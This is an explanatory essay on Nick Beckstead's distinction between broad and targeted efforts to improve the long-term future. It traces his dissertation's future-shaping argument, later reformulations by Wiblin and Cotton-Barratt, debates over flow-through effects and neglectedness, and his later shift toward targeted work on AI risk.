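# Broad and targeted ways of improving the long-term future: Nick Beckstead's distinction

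## What Beckstead meant by broad and targeted

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future are the most important thing about our actions, or at least a large part of what matters about them. People who accept it could work on one identified danger, such as an asteroid on course for Earth, or they could try to make civilization better at coping with whatever dangers arise, through better schools, science or government. The philosopher Nick Beckstead drew this contrast in 2013, calling the first kind of work targeted and the second broad. Many authors say "narrow" instead of "targeted". The terms caught on among effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and who have argued over the distinction ever since.

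### The argument behind the distinction

Beckstead needed the distinction because of a larger argument, which he set out in his doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He calls it the rough future-shaping argument, and it has five steps:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If it may survive that long, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
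3. Some things humanity could do would be expected to shape how our descendants develop, in "not-ridiculously-small ways".
4. If the future has that much expected value, and we can shape it to that degree, then what matters most from a global perspective is doing what is best for the path our descendants follow.
5. Therefore, that is what matters most.

Expected value here means the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. "Humanity" includes any valuable successors we might have, whether or not they belong to our species. A change that makes the future one millionth better is big enough for step 3. "Matters" refers only to good and bad consequences. Beckstead leaves aside whose duty it is to act and how much the present generation owes to later ones.

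Step 2 rests on four assumptions about value. A period of history in which people live good lives is better than one in which nothing of value happens. The value a period adds to history as a whole doesn't depend on what happens in other periods, or on when it occurs. An uncertain prospect is worth its expected value. Much of the dissertation defends these assumptions against rival views in population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how good it is for additional people to exist.

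Beckstead gives humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it gets that far, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. Together these imply an expected future of at least 10 billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. By this calculation, the cut is a hundred times better than making the present century go twice as well, if we ignore the side effects of both.

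Nearly all of this comes from the 100-trillion-year possibility. With only the 1% chance of a billion years, the same cut in risk adds ten years, which is worth less than doubling the value of the century. The comparison therefore depends heavily on a guess about a very remote possibility. Beckstead acknowledges that his case is speculative. He says he doesn't have great confidence in the thesis and asks only that readers give it more credence than most thoughtful people do.

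### How an action today could reach the far future

Step 3 requires explaining how anything we do now could matter in a million years. Beckstead begins with the example of curing a child's blindness. The child's better life is a proximate benefit, meaning one that is fairly quick and predictable. The cure also has ripple effects. His parents have more free time, his school spends less on educating him, and he grows up to be a more productive worker. Each person he affects goes on to affect others. The charity evaluator GiveWell calls these flow-through effects, which is also the title of its 2013 blog post, *Flow-through effects*.

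Some ripple effects only make things happen sooner. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have, so his lasting contribution was mostly to make it arrive earlier. Beckstead calls this "speeding up development", meaning that the world moves faster along a path it would have followed anyway.

Beckstead suggests picturing the world's trajectory as a set of graphs over time, showing things like how rich people are, how happy they are, and how far science has advanced. A trajectory change gives some of these lines a different shape for a very long time. His examples include the rise of Christianity and the US Constitution. The men who wrote the Constitution could easily have written something else, and their text is now hard to amend.

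An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear war is one of Beckstead's examples. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme trajectory change, while the loss of a well-loved species of dolphin would be a tiny one. Beckstead insists on the wider category of trajectory changes because a lasting shift in values or social norms might make the whole future a thousandth better without preventing a catastrophe. Such a shift would be worth much less than preventing extinction, but it might be much easier to bring about.

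### A spectrum, and an open question

Beckstead then arranges ways of shaping the far future along a spectrum from broad to targeted. Improving education for talented youth is very broad, stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth is very targeted, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls somewhere between. He writes that broad approaches "focus on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects", while targeted approaches aim at more specific effects on the far future, or at a relatively narrow class of good ripple effects.

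That last clause implies that targeted work can have ripple effects too. It counts as targeted because somebody can say in advance which of those effects they want. The benefits of broad work must also be partly foreseeable, or nobody would have any reason to expect them. A donor who pays for a school for gifted teenagers expects good to come of it, but she can't predict that one pupil will design a vaccine and another will persuade two governments not to go to war.

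Beckstead points out that anyone who accepts the future-shaping argument but still judges good works by their proximate benefits, as nearly everyone does, is betting that the ripple effects of everyday good works do more for the far future than the best targeted projects could. The bet might be a good one, but nobody knew how far those effects extended or even how positive they were, so nobody knew how broad or targeted the best opportunities were. As far as he could tell, nobody was seriously investigating the question either. He returns to it at the end of his third chapter and leaves it open.

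If the best opportunities are targeted, we next need to find the largest existential risks and ask whether we could prepare for them at a bearable cost. If they are broad, we need to learn which good works have the largest ripple effects of the right kind. Beckstead believes that reducing suffering on factory farms has very little effect on the far future, so he ranks it lower than he used to. He also finds it plausible that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. He doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects, so his guesses are weak evidence. But they do show that broad work, as he understands it, differs from ordinary charity in more than its justification, since it may rank good causes in an order that most charitable people would reject.

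### The definition shifts

In the dissertation, the test is whether anyone can foresee the benefits. Within months, Beckstead was instead distinguishing broad from targeted work by what it improves. In July 2013 he gave a talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, at a weekend meeting of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its abstract describes a choice between focusing on specific pivotal challenges and opportunities, and enhancing humanity's capacity to deal with a broad range of them.

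Beckstead gave some idea of what such a capacity consists of in an interview from the same month, Muehlhauser's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*. He thought how well humanity handles a challenge often depends on how well placed people are to cooperate, how intelligent they are, what tools and concepts they have, how easily they can get information, and how good their motives are. He described the considerations in his talk as very rough and very preliminary.

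He made nearly the same distinction that November in an essay with Carl Shulman, a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A philanthropist had asked them what they would do if money were no constraint. Their reply, *A Long-run Perspective on Strategic Cause Selection and Philanthropy*, describes two ways to face the next hundred years or so. We can prepare for specific challenges, such as nuclear security, climate change, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence, or we can enhance general capacities through faster economic growth, better political coordination, better decision-making and more education.

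A third version appears in an interview by Wiblin (2017), *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*. Beckstead was by then making grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, and had come to favour targeted work more than he once did. He said that a narrow strategy bets on a specific problem or kind of outcome, while a broad one might help "in many types of outcomes", including ones that nobody has thought of yet. His main example of a broad improvement was a world in which pundits and governments all made precise forecasts and were held accountable for them, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock has urged. Beckstead agreed ("Yeah, pretty much") when Wiblin suggested that the difference was between being useful in one scenario and being useful in many.

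These tests often agree. Deflecting an asteroid is targeted on all of them, and better schooling is broad on all of them. But each test measures something different, and only foreseeability, the dissertation's test, depends on who is judging. Suppose an epidemiologist supports a disease laboratory because she can trace each step by which it would stop a pandemic, and a mayor funds the same laboratory because laboratories are often useful. Her work is targeted and his is broad by the dissertation's test, although the other two tests would classify their work the same way.

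### Paths and steps

Two years after the dissertation, Robert Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours suspected that people were talking past one another. In a short post, *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?* (2015), he listed properties that they might have in mind when they call a plan broad or narrow:

- how long the path is from the action to its effect;
- how many possible paths there are;
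- in how many future scenarios the path works;
- how many weak steps it has, meaning steps that might well not happen;
- whether a weak step comes early or late;
- whether the plan starts with few routes and then opens up, or starts with many and then narrows.

A plan can be broad in one of these respects and narrow in another. Wiblin gives the example of lobbying for a change in education policy. The plan depends on a single step, changing the law, but after that the reform may do good in many ways. He thinks most real plans mix broad and narrow stages like this.

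Cotton-Barratt (2015), in a comment on the post, proposed separate names for two of these properties. He calls a plan broad if many paths lead to its goal, and narrow or targeted if few do. He calls it indirect if the paths are long, and direct if they are short. The EA Forum's entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions* illustrates this usage. Promoting peace can lower existential risk in countless ways, each a long sequence of events, so it is broad and indirect. Handing out bed nets saves lives in one way, with three steps (someone distributes the net, someone hangs it, the net keeps off mosquitoes), so it is narrow and direct.

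Wiblin had put the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, on his list of things people typically call *broader*. Both classifications of bed nets can be right, because they assume different goals, and the number of paths depends on the goal. If the aim is to save lives from malaria, there is one short path from the nets to the goal. Wiblin mentions general human empowerment as the goal, and the nets can contribute to that along many paths, through everything the survivors and their families go on to do.

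An invented example shows why the number of steps and paths matters. Suppose a plan has one path of five steps, and each step is 80% likely to succeed if the ones before it did. The plan then has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of success. Now suppose the plan has four such paths, independent of each other, and only one needs to succeed. All four fail about 20% of the time, so the plan succeeds about 80% of the time. If all four paths also need one shared step that is 50% likely, such as the passage of a law, the plan's chance of success drops to about 40%.

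Cotton-Barratt is "particularly suspicious" of plans that are both indirect and narrow because he worries about mistakes in our reasoning. If one step in the earlier example really has a 20% chance of working instead of 80%, the single-path plan's chance of success falls from 33% to 8%. The plan with four independent paths, one of which contains the bad step, falls only from 80% to 72%. More steps give us more places to go wrong, and when there is only one path, any error damages the whole plan. He adds that direct and narrow plans are usually easier to check, so he would hold them to a higher standard of proof than broad ones.

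Breadth protects a plan only to the extent that its paths are independent. If the mistake is about the shared law, and the law's chance was 10% all along, the four-path plan's chance of success falls from 40% to 8%, and having four paths hasn't helped. Adding paths also doesn't make the outcome good. Wiblin imagines a plan with many paths to better forecasting, where better forecasting turns out to do harm. The extra paths then make the harm more likely.

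Counting steps is less reliable than counting paths. Wiblin admits that it is hard to know what should count as a step, and suggests ignoring anything at least 99% likely to happen. But we can still combine steps. If we describe the five steps above as a single step with a 33% chance, an indirect plan becomes a direct one, though its chance of success is the same. It is safer to ask how likely each path is to work as a whole, and which failures would block several paths at once.

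### Five causes, sorted

Beckstead and Shulman's essay is a good place to try out the definitions because it names five causes they wanted to investigate first. They would have funded these at the start mainly to learn how they compared with other causes, and they didn't claim that these five were the best.

Immigration reform means loosening the restrictions that rich countries with strong institutions place on newcomers, especially those from poor countries. Many workers would produce far more if they could move. Improved forecasting covers training in probability, ways of combining expert judgments, and prediction markets. Philanthropic infrastructure means organizations that help people do good without tying them to one cause, such as GiveWell or 80,000 Hours. Work on global catastrophic risk deals with specific threats of extinction. Meta-research is work to improve how scientists do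 research and to make it easier for outsiders to tell what a field has established.

Applying each test in turn gives roughly this:

| Cause | Can anyone foresee the far-future benefits? | General capacity or specific challenge? | Helps in how many scenarios? | How many causal paths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration reform | No: broad | Capacity: broad | Many: broad | Many, but all behind a change in the law |
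| Forecasting | In part: in between | Capacity: broad | Many: broad | Many, if decision-makers use the forecasts |
| Philanthropic infrastructure | No: broad | Capacity: broad | Many: broad | Depends on what donors later fund |
| Catastrophic risk | Yes: targeted | Challenge: targeted | One or several, depending on the project | Usually few |
| Meta-research | Mostly not: broad | Capacity: broad | Many: broad | Many |

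Only meta-research is clearly broad on every measure. Immigration reform looks just as broad except in the number of paths, where it resembles Wiblin's education lobbying. Beckstead and Shulman list political feasibility among the most plausible concerns about immigration reform. A donor who likes broad work because it doesn't depend on any single event therefore has reason to hesitate about it, but one who likes broad work because the future is unpredictable does not.

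Forecasting is a less extreme case because its intended ripple effects are of one recognizable kind, better decisions by governments and firms. That puts it closer to the middle of the dissertation's spectrum, even though Beckstead used it in 2017 to explain what a broad intervention is.

Asteroid tracking is easy to classify as targeted work on catastrophic risk. But Beckstead and Shulman's examples of such work also include turning cellulose, the tough fibre in plants, into food. This would help after a nuclear winter, an asteroid impact or anything else that ruined the world's harvests. By the 2017 test, that makes it fairly broad, even though its benefit is easy to foresee and they list it under specific threats.

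Philanthropic infrastructure is the hardest to classify. Its purpose is to build up money and talent for causes that people will identify later, which seems very broad, but the result could be very narrow if those people all decide to spend the money on one technical problem in AI safety. When Wiblin asked about his own career in 2017, Beckstead put promoting effective altruism "somewhere in between" because the movement might do both broad and targeted work.

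## The case for broad work

In 2013 Beckstead thought that people who cared about the far future weren't taking broad work seriously enough. Many of them had concluded from the size of the future that they should work on specific dangers, and he didn't think that followed.

### Lasting changes short of catastrophe

They often cited Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom had argued that because the future could be so large, even slightly reducing the risk of losing it is worth more than reaching it much sooner. Beckstead also quotes Bostrom's rule of thumb, called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

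Beckstead accepted much of this, and in May 2013 he proposed an adjustment. It goes roughly as follows:

1. As the future-shaping argument concludes, our effect on the far future matters most.
2. Preventing an existential catastrophe is one way to have a lasting effect. Improving values, social norms or political systems for good is another.
3. A smaller improvement may be so much easier to bring about that this makes up for its smaller value.
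4. So the size of the future gives us a reason to seek positive trajectory changes in general, and no special reason to concentrate on existential risk.
5. We can list the largest existential risks and study how to reduce each one. Nobody can list in advance the many small changes that will turn out to last.
6. So the best ways of producing those changes may be broad, such as better education, better science or a better political system.

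Some invented numbers show how step 3 could work. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million adds a millionth to the expected value of the future. So does a project with a 1% chance of making the whole future one ten-thousandth better. Which is easier depends on the projects, and the size of the future doesn't help us choose between them.

Beckstead said that these considerations favour broad work but didn't think they settled the matter. Targeted plans often have many speculative steps, and it is hard to tell whether they are making progress. But broad plans depend on assumptions about how ordinary good works change the world's trajectory, and those are speculative too.

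Beckstead sent the argument to Bostrom, who replied by email that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes. One example would be humanity becoming permanently stuck in a state far worse than it could have reached, even if everybody were still alive. Bostrom also gave a reason to care less about smaller changes, which is that civilizations that survive and are good enough may converge over time on the best path. Slightly worse social norms today would then make no difference in the end. He conceded that if the likely futures vary continuously from bad to good, existential risk is a less useful concept, and we would need a more complicated calculation.

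Bostrom also wrote that maxipok leaves open whether we best reduce existential risk directly or indirectly. Someone who accepts the rule could still spend her life improving schools. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, drew a similar conclusion from Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which seems to cover economic and technological stagnation. If it does, minimizing existential risk might include "any contribution to general human empowerment" (GiveWell 2014).

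Whether small improvements last is therefore important to Beckstead's argument. The research group Forethought has recently reopened the question in essays that reject a sharp split between very good and very bad futures. Without that split, humanity could survive and still lose much of what it might have had, so a small permanent improvement would be worth a great deal. This helps with steps 2 to 4 but doesn't establish step 6, because some lasting changes are easy to see coming. In 1787, anyone who wanted to shape American government knew to go to Philadelphia, where delegates were writing the Constitution. Beckstead uses the Constitution as an example of a decision people could recognize as momentous, although they would have struggled to say which clauses to fight for.

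A lasting change is also easy to confuse with a head start. In an email exchange published as *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Beckstead 2014), Karnofsky suggested that anyone who cares greatly about making the future 1% better should lean towards broad empowerment, including bed nets. Beckstead agreed that caring about such changes supports more emphasis on empowerment, relative to avoiding doomsday. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, asked how bed nets would make the *long-term* future 1% better, and whether the idea was that an Earth 1% more prosperous would end up colonizing 1% more of space. "I guess so", Karnofsky replied, adding that he hadn't thought about it much. But a richer Earth might just reach the same destination sooner, much as Edison gave the world light bulbs it would have had without him. To count as a trajectory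 change, the extra 1% would have to persist after everyone else's progress had caught up.

### What people in 1500 and 1800 could have known

Step 5 is about our ignorance, and several writers have tried to show its extent by imagining altruists of the past. In Beckstead's version, somebody in 1500 reads about a telephone in a novel and decides to help future people communicate over long distances as well as they can. He knows almost nothing about how a telephone might work, so it would be silly for him to draft designs. He would do better to become a teacher, or to fight political and religious threats to science, and leave the design to people who can build a telephone.

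The EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions presents this as evidence from the historical record. In the dissertation it has a more limited purpose. Beckstead is discussing people who prefer any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, to any finite good, and he asks whether they would have to behave strangely in practice. Perhaps not, he suggests. If infinite value is attainable, our descendants will be much better at attaining it than we are, so these people could simply help humanity to survive and flourish. The telephone is an analogy for that, and in the next paragraph Beckstead says it depends on three conditions:

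- future people will want the thing, if it is possible at all;
- they will be vastly better at getting it;
- nobody can do much about it directly now.

These three conditions are demanding. People in 1500 could leave the telephone to the nineteenth century without losing it for ever. But if an asteroid will arrive in thirty years, we can't leave it to people who are better at deflecting asteroids, because they will never exist if we fail. There may also be plenty we can do now. Beckstead mentions that astronomers have already tracked most of the large asteroids near Earth. The telephone story supports leaving a problem to our successors when it has no deadline. Whether AI meets the three conditions is a separate question.

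In a 2013 essay quoted on the EA Forum, Brian Tomasik imagines an effective altruist in 1800, who would not know most of modern economics, physics, biology or game theory. Tomasik thinks this person would almost certainly be wrong about which specific issue would matter most centuries later, but might have guessed correctly that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everybody would be important. Tomasik suspects that these are still among our best options.

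In 2014, Gwern Branwen gave the example of an Englishman in 1500 who realizes that preventing the destruction of humanity is the most important possible task, and so spends his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse. His research is worthless, but through ordinary work, investment or scientific discovery he could have added a little to the growth that eventually gave us vaccines, rockets and the money to pay for reducing existential risk.

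Tomasik and Branwen agree that the targeted altruist would have failed, but they recommend different alternatives. The economic growth that Branwen recommends also gave us nuclear weapons, which Tomasik's altruist might have regretted because he cared about peace. Both also chose targeted projects that were bound to look bad. But Edward Jenner published his work on smallpox vaccination in 1798, and someone who devoted himself to spreading the vaccine in 1800 would have been working on a specific problem that stayed important until the disease was eradicated in the 1970s.

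Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on existential risk, has replied that the comparison with earlier centuries is misleading. Most existential risk today comes from human technologies, and people have developed those technologies only since about the middle of the twentieth century. Branwen's Englishman had hardly anything to aim at. We do, so targeted work should accomplish far more now than it could have then. (Ord also argues from how little money targeted work receives, which is a point about neglectedness and doesn't depend on history.)

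This argument is convincing against Branwen. It is less convincing against Tomasik, since the worst dangers of the year 2200 may be as unfamiliar to us as a nuclear reactor would have been in 1800. But Tomasik only doubts our ability to pick a specific focus "more than a few decades out", and Ord is defending work on dangers that we can already describe and that may arrive within those decades, so both could be right.

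### Flow-through effects

Karnofsky's case for broad work relies on what has happened since the Industrial Revolution. In the 2013 post on flow-through effects, GiveWell observed that quality of life has improved since then in nearly every measurable way, and that rich countries do better than poor ones on nearly every measure, from life expectancy to civil rights. Many fears about new technology hadn't come true. American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which cause acid rain, rose in the mid-twentieth century and then fell to much lower levels. Karnofsky allowed that we might be safer from global catastrophes if economic development had never begun, but faster development from here looked safer to him than slower development.

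Beckstead inferred that people tend to do good when they gain wealth, education and free time. If so, the indirect benefits of helping someone could far exceed the direct ones, and work on any problem might help with many others. For example, handing out bed nets could conceivably be the best way to improve women's education.

Ord objected in the comments that a correlation between wealth and good lives doesn't show that wealth causes them. He also doubted that the effects were large. From the world's annual output, then about $70 trillion, he estimated a total stock of value of roughly $1,400 trillion. He argued that doubling this stock wouldn't come close to doubling human wellbeing, because extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, so it might take an enormous amount of untargeted wealth creation to achieve much. Karnofsky agreed that his post was far from conclusive.

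Beckstead asked why flow-through effects should change anyone's priorities. If solving one problem helps people ten times as much as solving another, he would expect it to have ten times the flow-through effects. Karnofsky answered with an example. Suppose we have a 10% chance of solving an easy problem, which would save 1,000 lives, and a 0.1% chance of solving a hard one, which would save a million. Counting only direct effects, working on the hard problem saves 1,000 lives in expectation, and working on the easy one saves 100. Then suppose each person saved has a 1% chance of taking up the remaining problem, with the same odds of success as ours. Solving the easy problem would give us about ten people working on the hard one, and roughly a 1% chance that they solve it. Karnofsky concluded that the easy problem is better by about a factor of ten.

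He seems to have left out the 90% chance that we fail at the easy problem and save nobody. With that included, the easy problem is worth about 1,100 expected lives and the hard one about 1,000. Beckstead objected instead that the example contains one benefit big enough to outweigh everything else. He later granted that the example might apply where success is all or nothing and changes the world enormously, and that such cases are important.

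Beckstead also thought that bed nets were unlikely to do more about a narrow problem, such as publication bias in science, than projects designed to address it. The more broadly we define the problem, the more plausible Karnofsky's claim becomes. If the problem is that the future might go less well than it could, Beckstead found it plausible that bed nets could do more than projects aimed at it directly.

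In August 2013, five people debated by phone whether research could determine how large these effects are. In the transcript, *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that very little was known about the long-run effects of empowerment and that more people should study them. Another participant wanted GiveWell to spend less time on how many deaths bed nets prevent, and more on how lower infant mortality affects a country after 50, 100 or 1,000 years. Karnofsky thought these questions were very important but doubted that he would make progress on them. He wouldn't trust a rough calculation about the next few thousand years enough to drop a promising cause.

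That is a sensible reason to keep an open mind about causes. It also leaves him with little evidence, apart from two good centuries, that flow-through effects reach the far future. Still, GiveWell maintained that even someone who fully accepts "Astronomical Waste" has good reason to consider giving to its top charities because of these effects.

### A hundred expected years

Beckstead tried a rough calculation. Many ordinary good deeds make people more productive and so speed up development a little, which could reduce existential risk. Faster progress in the past let astronomers track dangerous asteroids sooner, and faster progress now might bring forward the institutions or technologies that make nuclear war unlikely.

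Suppose the next 100 years carry a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war causes extinction. Suppose also that if we got through the same period of development in 99 years, the risk of the initial war would be 1% lower. Speeding up development by one year would then reduce the risk of extinction by

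1% × 1% × 1% × 1% = 10⁻⁸,

or one in a hundred million. Multiplied by an expected future of 10¹⁰ years, that gives 100 expected years of civilization, which is far more than the single year gained directly.

As with Beckstead's other estimates, nearly all of this gain depends on the slim chance that humanity lasts 100 trillion years. If we count only the 1% chance that it lasts a billion years, the gain is about five weeks. Even if the gain is 100 years, moving the entire world forward by a year would be worth a hundredth as much as targeted work that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million.

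Beckstead calls the calculation speculative and says he is open to somebody else finding that the same speed-up would lose 100 expected years. He thinks the effects are unlikely to cancel out. But if we have no idea whether the true figure is plus 100 or minus 100, our expected gain is zero, however large the actual effect is. The calculation gives us a good reason to study how development affects existential risk, but we also need some evidence about whether the effect is good or bad before we have a reason to speed development up.

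### Helping people who do harm

Wiblin pressed this point in the 2017 interview, arguing that tools that make people more productive also help those who do harm, intentionally or not. He thought harmful activity might even be most of what humans do. He agreed that life had improved over the past few centuries, but noted that people now have several ways to drive humanity extinct and had none in the 1800s.

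In reply, Beckstead distinguished two kinds of risk. Once countries have nuclear arsenals, every year brings some chance of war, so the faster we reach a safer state, the fewer dangerous years we live through. Other risks come from reaching a certain stage, such as the invention of a new weapon, and we face them however fast we progress. If we get there sooner, we may have less time to prepare. His 100-year calculation covers only the yearly kind of risk. If faster progress also raised some other risk of extinction by one in a hundred million, that would cancel the gain.

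On balance Beckstead still favoured faster growth. He thought people in growing economies are more peaceful and more willing to accept social progress, citing Benjamin Friedman's book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*. He also expected that powerful AI, if society developed it successfully, would remove many other risks, though he called this view very debatable and admitted that we would be less prepared if AI came sooner.

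Beckstead and Wiblin agreed more readily about other kinds of broad work. Better moral values seem unlikely to do much damage, and Beckstead thought the same of greater wisdom and better-functioning bureaucracies. Wiblin could imagine a country using good forecasts against its rivals, but he thought most countries would be glad if others could foresee the effects of their actions. So the objection applies mostly to economic growth and general productivity, the kinds of broad work that Karnofsky and Branwen had emphasized.

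### Lives in rich and poor countries

Beckstead's reasoning about ripple effects also led to the most criticized passage in his dissertation, which compares saving lives in rich and poor countries. He writes that by ordinary humanitarian standards, the two are about equally important if the lives improve by similar amounts. But saving lives in poor countries may have significantly smaller ripple effects, he argues, because rich countries are more innovative and productive. So it "now seems more plausible" to him that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important, "other things being equal".

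Beckstead holds cost equal, but in practice saving a life costs far more in a rich country than in a poor one. If, for example, it costs $5,000 in a poor country and $1 million in a rich one, a donor should prefer the rich country only if each life saved there does more than 200 times as much good, including ripple effects. In his comments on the GiveWell post, the same month he submitted the dissertation, Beckstead made the related point that the people who contribute most to general human empowerment are often the hardest to help.

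The philosopher Émile P. Torres quoted the passage in a short book against longtermism and argued that giving to the rich on these grounds would reinforce racial subordination. Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, answered that longtermists aren't committed to giving money to rich people, and that the people they mean to benefit are future generations, who have no vote and no voice. Readers of the post disagreed about the passage. One, who had put Torres's essay on a course syllabus, found it very objectionable as written. Julia Wise, who knew Beckstead as a student, recalled that he was giving 10% of his graduate stipend to global poverty charities, and said that the phrase "other things being equal" was an important qualification. Torres was not persuaded by such defences and, in *A Harmful Idea*, accused a later defender, Avital Balwit of the Future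 of Humanity Institute, of getting almost everything about the criticisms wrong.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, defended Beckstead against the charge of racism but rejected his inference. He pointed out that in the twelfth century the same reasoning would have favoured saving someone in what is now Turkey, then far ahead in science, over someone in war-ravaged Britain. He worried that inequality may make societies unstable, so favouring the rich could have bad ripple effects whichever countries were rich.

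Beckstead's own caveat about his calculation also weakens the inference. Innovation and productivity make saving a life more important for the far future only if faster development makes that future better. If faster development makes extinction more likely, the same premises about rich countries would favour saving lives in poor ones.

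## The case for targeted work, and why Beckstead moved towards it

By 2017, when Wiblin interviewed him, Beckstead had become "more and more in favor of the targeted end of the spectrum". He was less sure that his work had shifted too, because he thought his dissertation and his research post at the Future of Humanity Institute had already been closer to targeted work than to broad.

Beckstead moved towards targeted work mainly because of AI. By then he had held some of his views for longer and argued about them more, and parts of them had stood up better than he expected. For a time he had been waiting to hear a "secret argument" that AI mattered less than it seemed to, one that better-informed people knew but weren't saying in public, but he mostly didn't hear one.

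How far this should have moved him depends on how likely he was to hear such an argument if it existed. Suppose he initially thought there was a 30% chance that one existed. Hearing nothing should lower that to about 8% if he had an 80% chance of hearing such an argument, but only to about 26% if he had a 20% chance. Beckstead had spent those years at the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, which both took the risk from AI seriously. He was well placed to hear objections from people who had studied the subject, but perhaps not from people who thought it wasn't worth studying.

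He also pointed out that broad goals are popular. Many people want faster economic growth, and everyone who wants their own company to succeed is contributing to it. Beckstead would have liked policymakers to care more about growth than they did, but he considered broad work less neglected than targeted work.

### Confidence in a model

Beckstead's rule was that the more confidence you have in an "inside view", a specific model of the situation worked out from its details, the more sense it makes to bet on targeted work. Broad work makes more sense if you think that the future is all unknown unknowns, and that nobody can plan more than five or ten years ahead for technologies that don't exist yet. Beckstead had come to think that we can anticipate some outcomes and prepare for them.

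Under this rule, people can favour targeted work even if they think their model of the future is probably wrong. Suppose a broad project does one unit of good whatever happens, while a targeted project does 20 units if a certain model is correct and nothing otherwise. The targeted project is better if the model is more than 5% likely to be correct. Beckstead didn't expect powerful AI within a couple of decades, but he thought it likely enough to be worth preparing for.

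The model has to include the remedy as well as the danger. If you are 50% sure that the danger is real, but only 10% sure that the project would help if it is, the project's overall chance of helping is back to 5%, and the two projects are equally good.

### Ord's argument from neglectedness

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that the popularity of broad goals is a reason to favor targeted work. He accepts that broad goals matter. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, he puts the existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and guesses that a tenth of it would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not fight each other. That is about 1.7 percentage points, more than he attributes to most of the specific dangers in the book. But broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work,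 according to an account of his argument on the EA Forum. He concludes that people who disagree, within reason, about the merits of the two should still put extra money into targeted work.

If we assume that returns are logarithmic, each doubling of a field's budget adds the same amount of good. A field that spends S dollars then does k × ln(S) good in total, and the next dollar adds k/S. The constant k measures how much good comes from increasing the budget by a given proportion.

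Suppose, for illustration, that the world spends $100 million a year on targeted work and $1 trillion on broad work. If k is the same for both, the next dollar does 10,000 times as much good in targeted work. For broad work to match it, its k would have to be 10,000 times as large.

That may be less demanding than it sounds. A 1% increase in broad spending would have to do 10,000 times as much for the far future as a 1% increase in targeted spending. The first increase costs $10 billion and the second costs $1 million, so we should expect the first to do much more. We can use the difference in funding to work out how large an advantage in k broad work needs, but we need other evidence to judge whether it has one.

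The logarithmic assumption is also uncertain. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) trace it to Nicholas Rescher's work on the growth of scientific knowledge, and to a more general argument by Owen Cotton-Barratt that applies when spending is neither very small nor very large. They call the case for it far from conclusive.

In *A critique of The Precipice*, written for a challenge to find faults in influential texts, four readers of the book object that Ord makes hardly any effort to estimate how tractable each risk is. They suspect that the risk from AI may be especially hard to reduce, because nobody has a precise account of how the problem would unfold. Tractability is part of k, so if they are right, k could be low for the work that had changed Beckstead's mind.

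A different objection is that most "broad" spending isn't aimed at the capacities that matter for the long run. Governments pay for schools so that children can read and find jobs, and for hospitals so that patients recover. If only one dollar in 1,000 goes to those capacities, the relevant broad spending in the example is $1 billion. The ratio then drops from 10,000 to 10, so broad work needs a k only ten times as large.

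But the other 999 dollars probably achieve some of the same results unintentionally. For example, a country that teaches everyone to read will find it easier to train epidemiologists. The right ratio is therefore somewhere between 10 and 10,000, depending on how much ordinary spending contributes.

This objection also supports only the kinds of broad work that few people fund. Greaves and Tarsney think long-term forecasting is quite neglected and many health systems in poor countries are badly short of money. They think extra effort in areas where governments and foundations are already active may do less good than providing bed nets, even counting its effect on existential risk. They are especially doubtful about trying to change moral values or political institutions permanently, because huge numbers of talented people have been trying to do so for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing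 directions.

### From catastrophe to the far future

Beckstead also thought it was easier to see how a catastrophe would affect the far future. He told Wiblin that better education or judgement might lead people to choose well at critical moments, but that it was much less clear what anyone should do about it. He found the case for preventing a global catastrophe "a lot more robust and straightforward", because a catastrophe could wipe us out or seriously damage whatever came afterwards.

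Greaves and Tarsney explain this by how effects persist. The further ahead we look, the harder it is to predict what any action will do, and most plans for the far future rely on speculation about very long causal chains. Extinction is an exception because it has a clear "lock-in" mechanism, since a species that dies out does not come back. By contrast, the next government may reverse a school reform.

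In 2013, Beckstead worried that targeted plans, such as research on the risk from AI, were speculative, had many steps and gave little feedback. The permanence of extinction clearly links a reduction in extinction risk to the far future, but this answers only part of his worry, because most of the doubtful steps come earlier, between making a grant and reducing the risk. A grant for AI safety research has to produce a useful finding, developers have to adopt it, and it has to work on systems that nobody has built yet.

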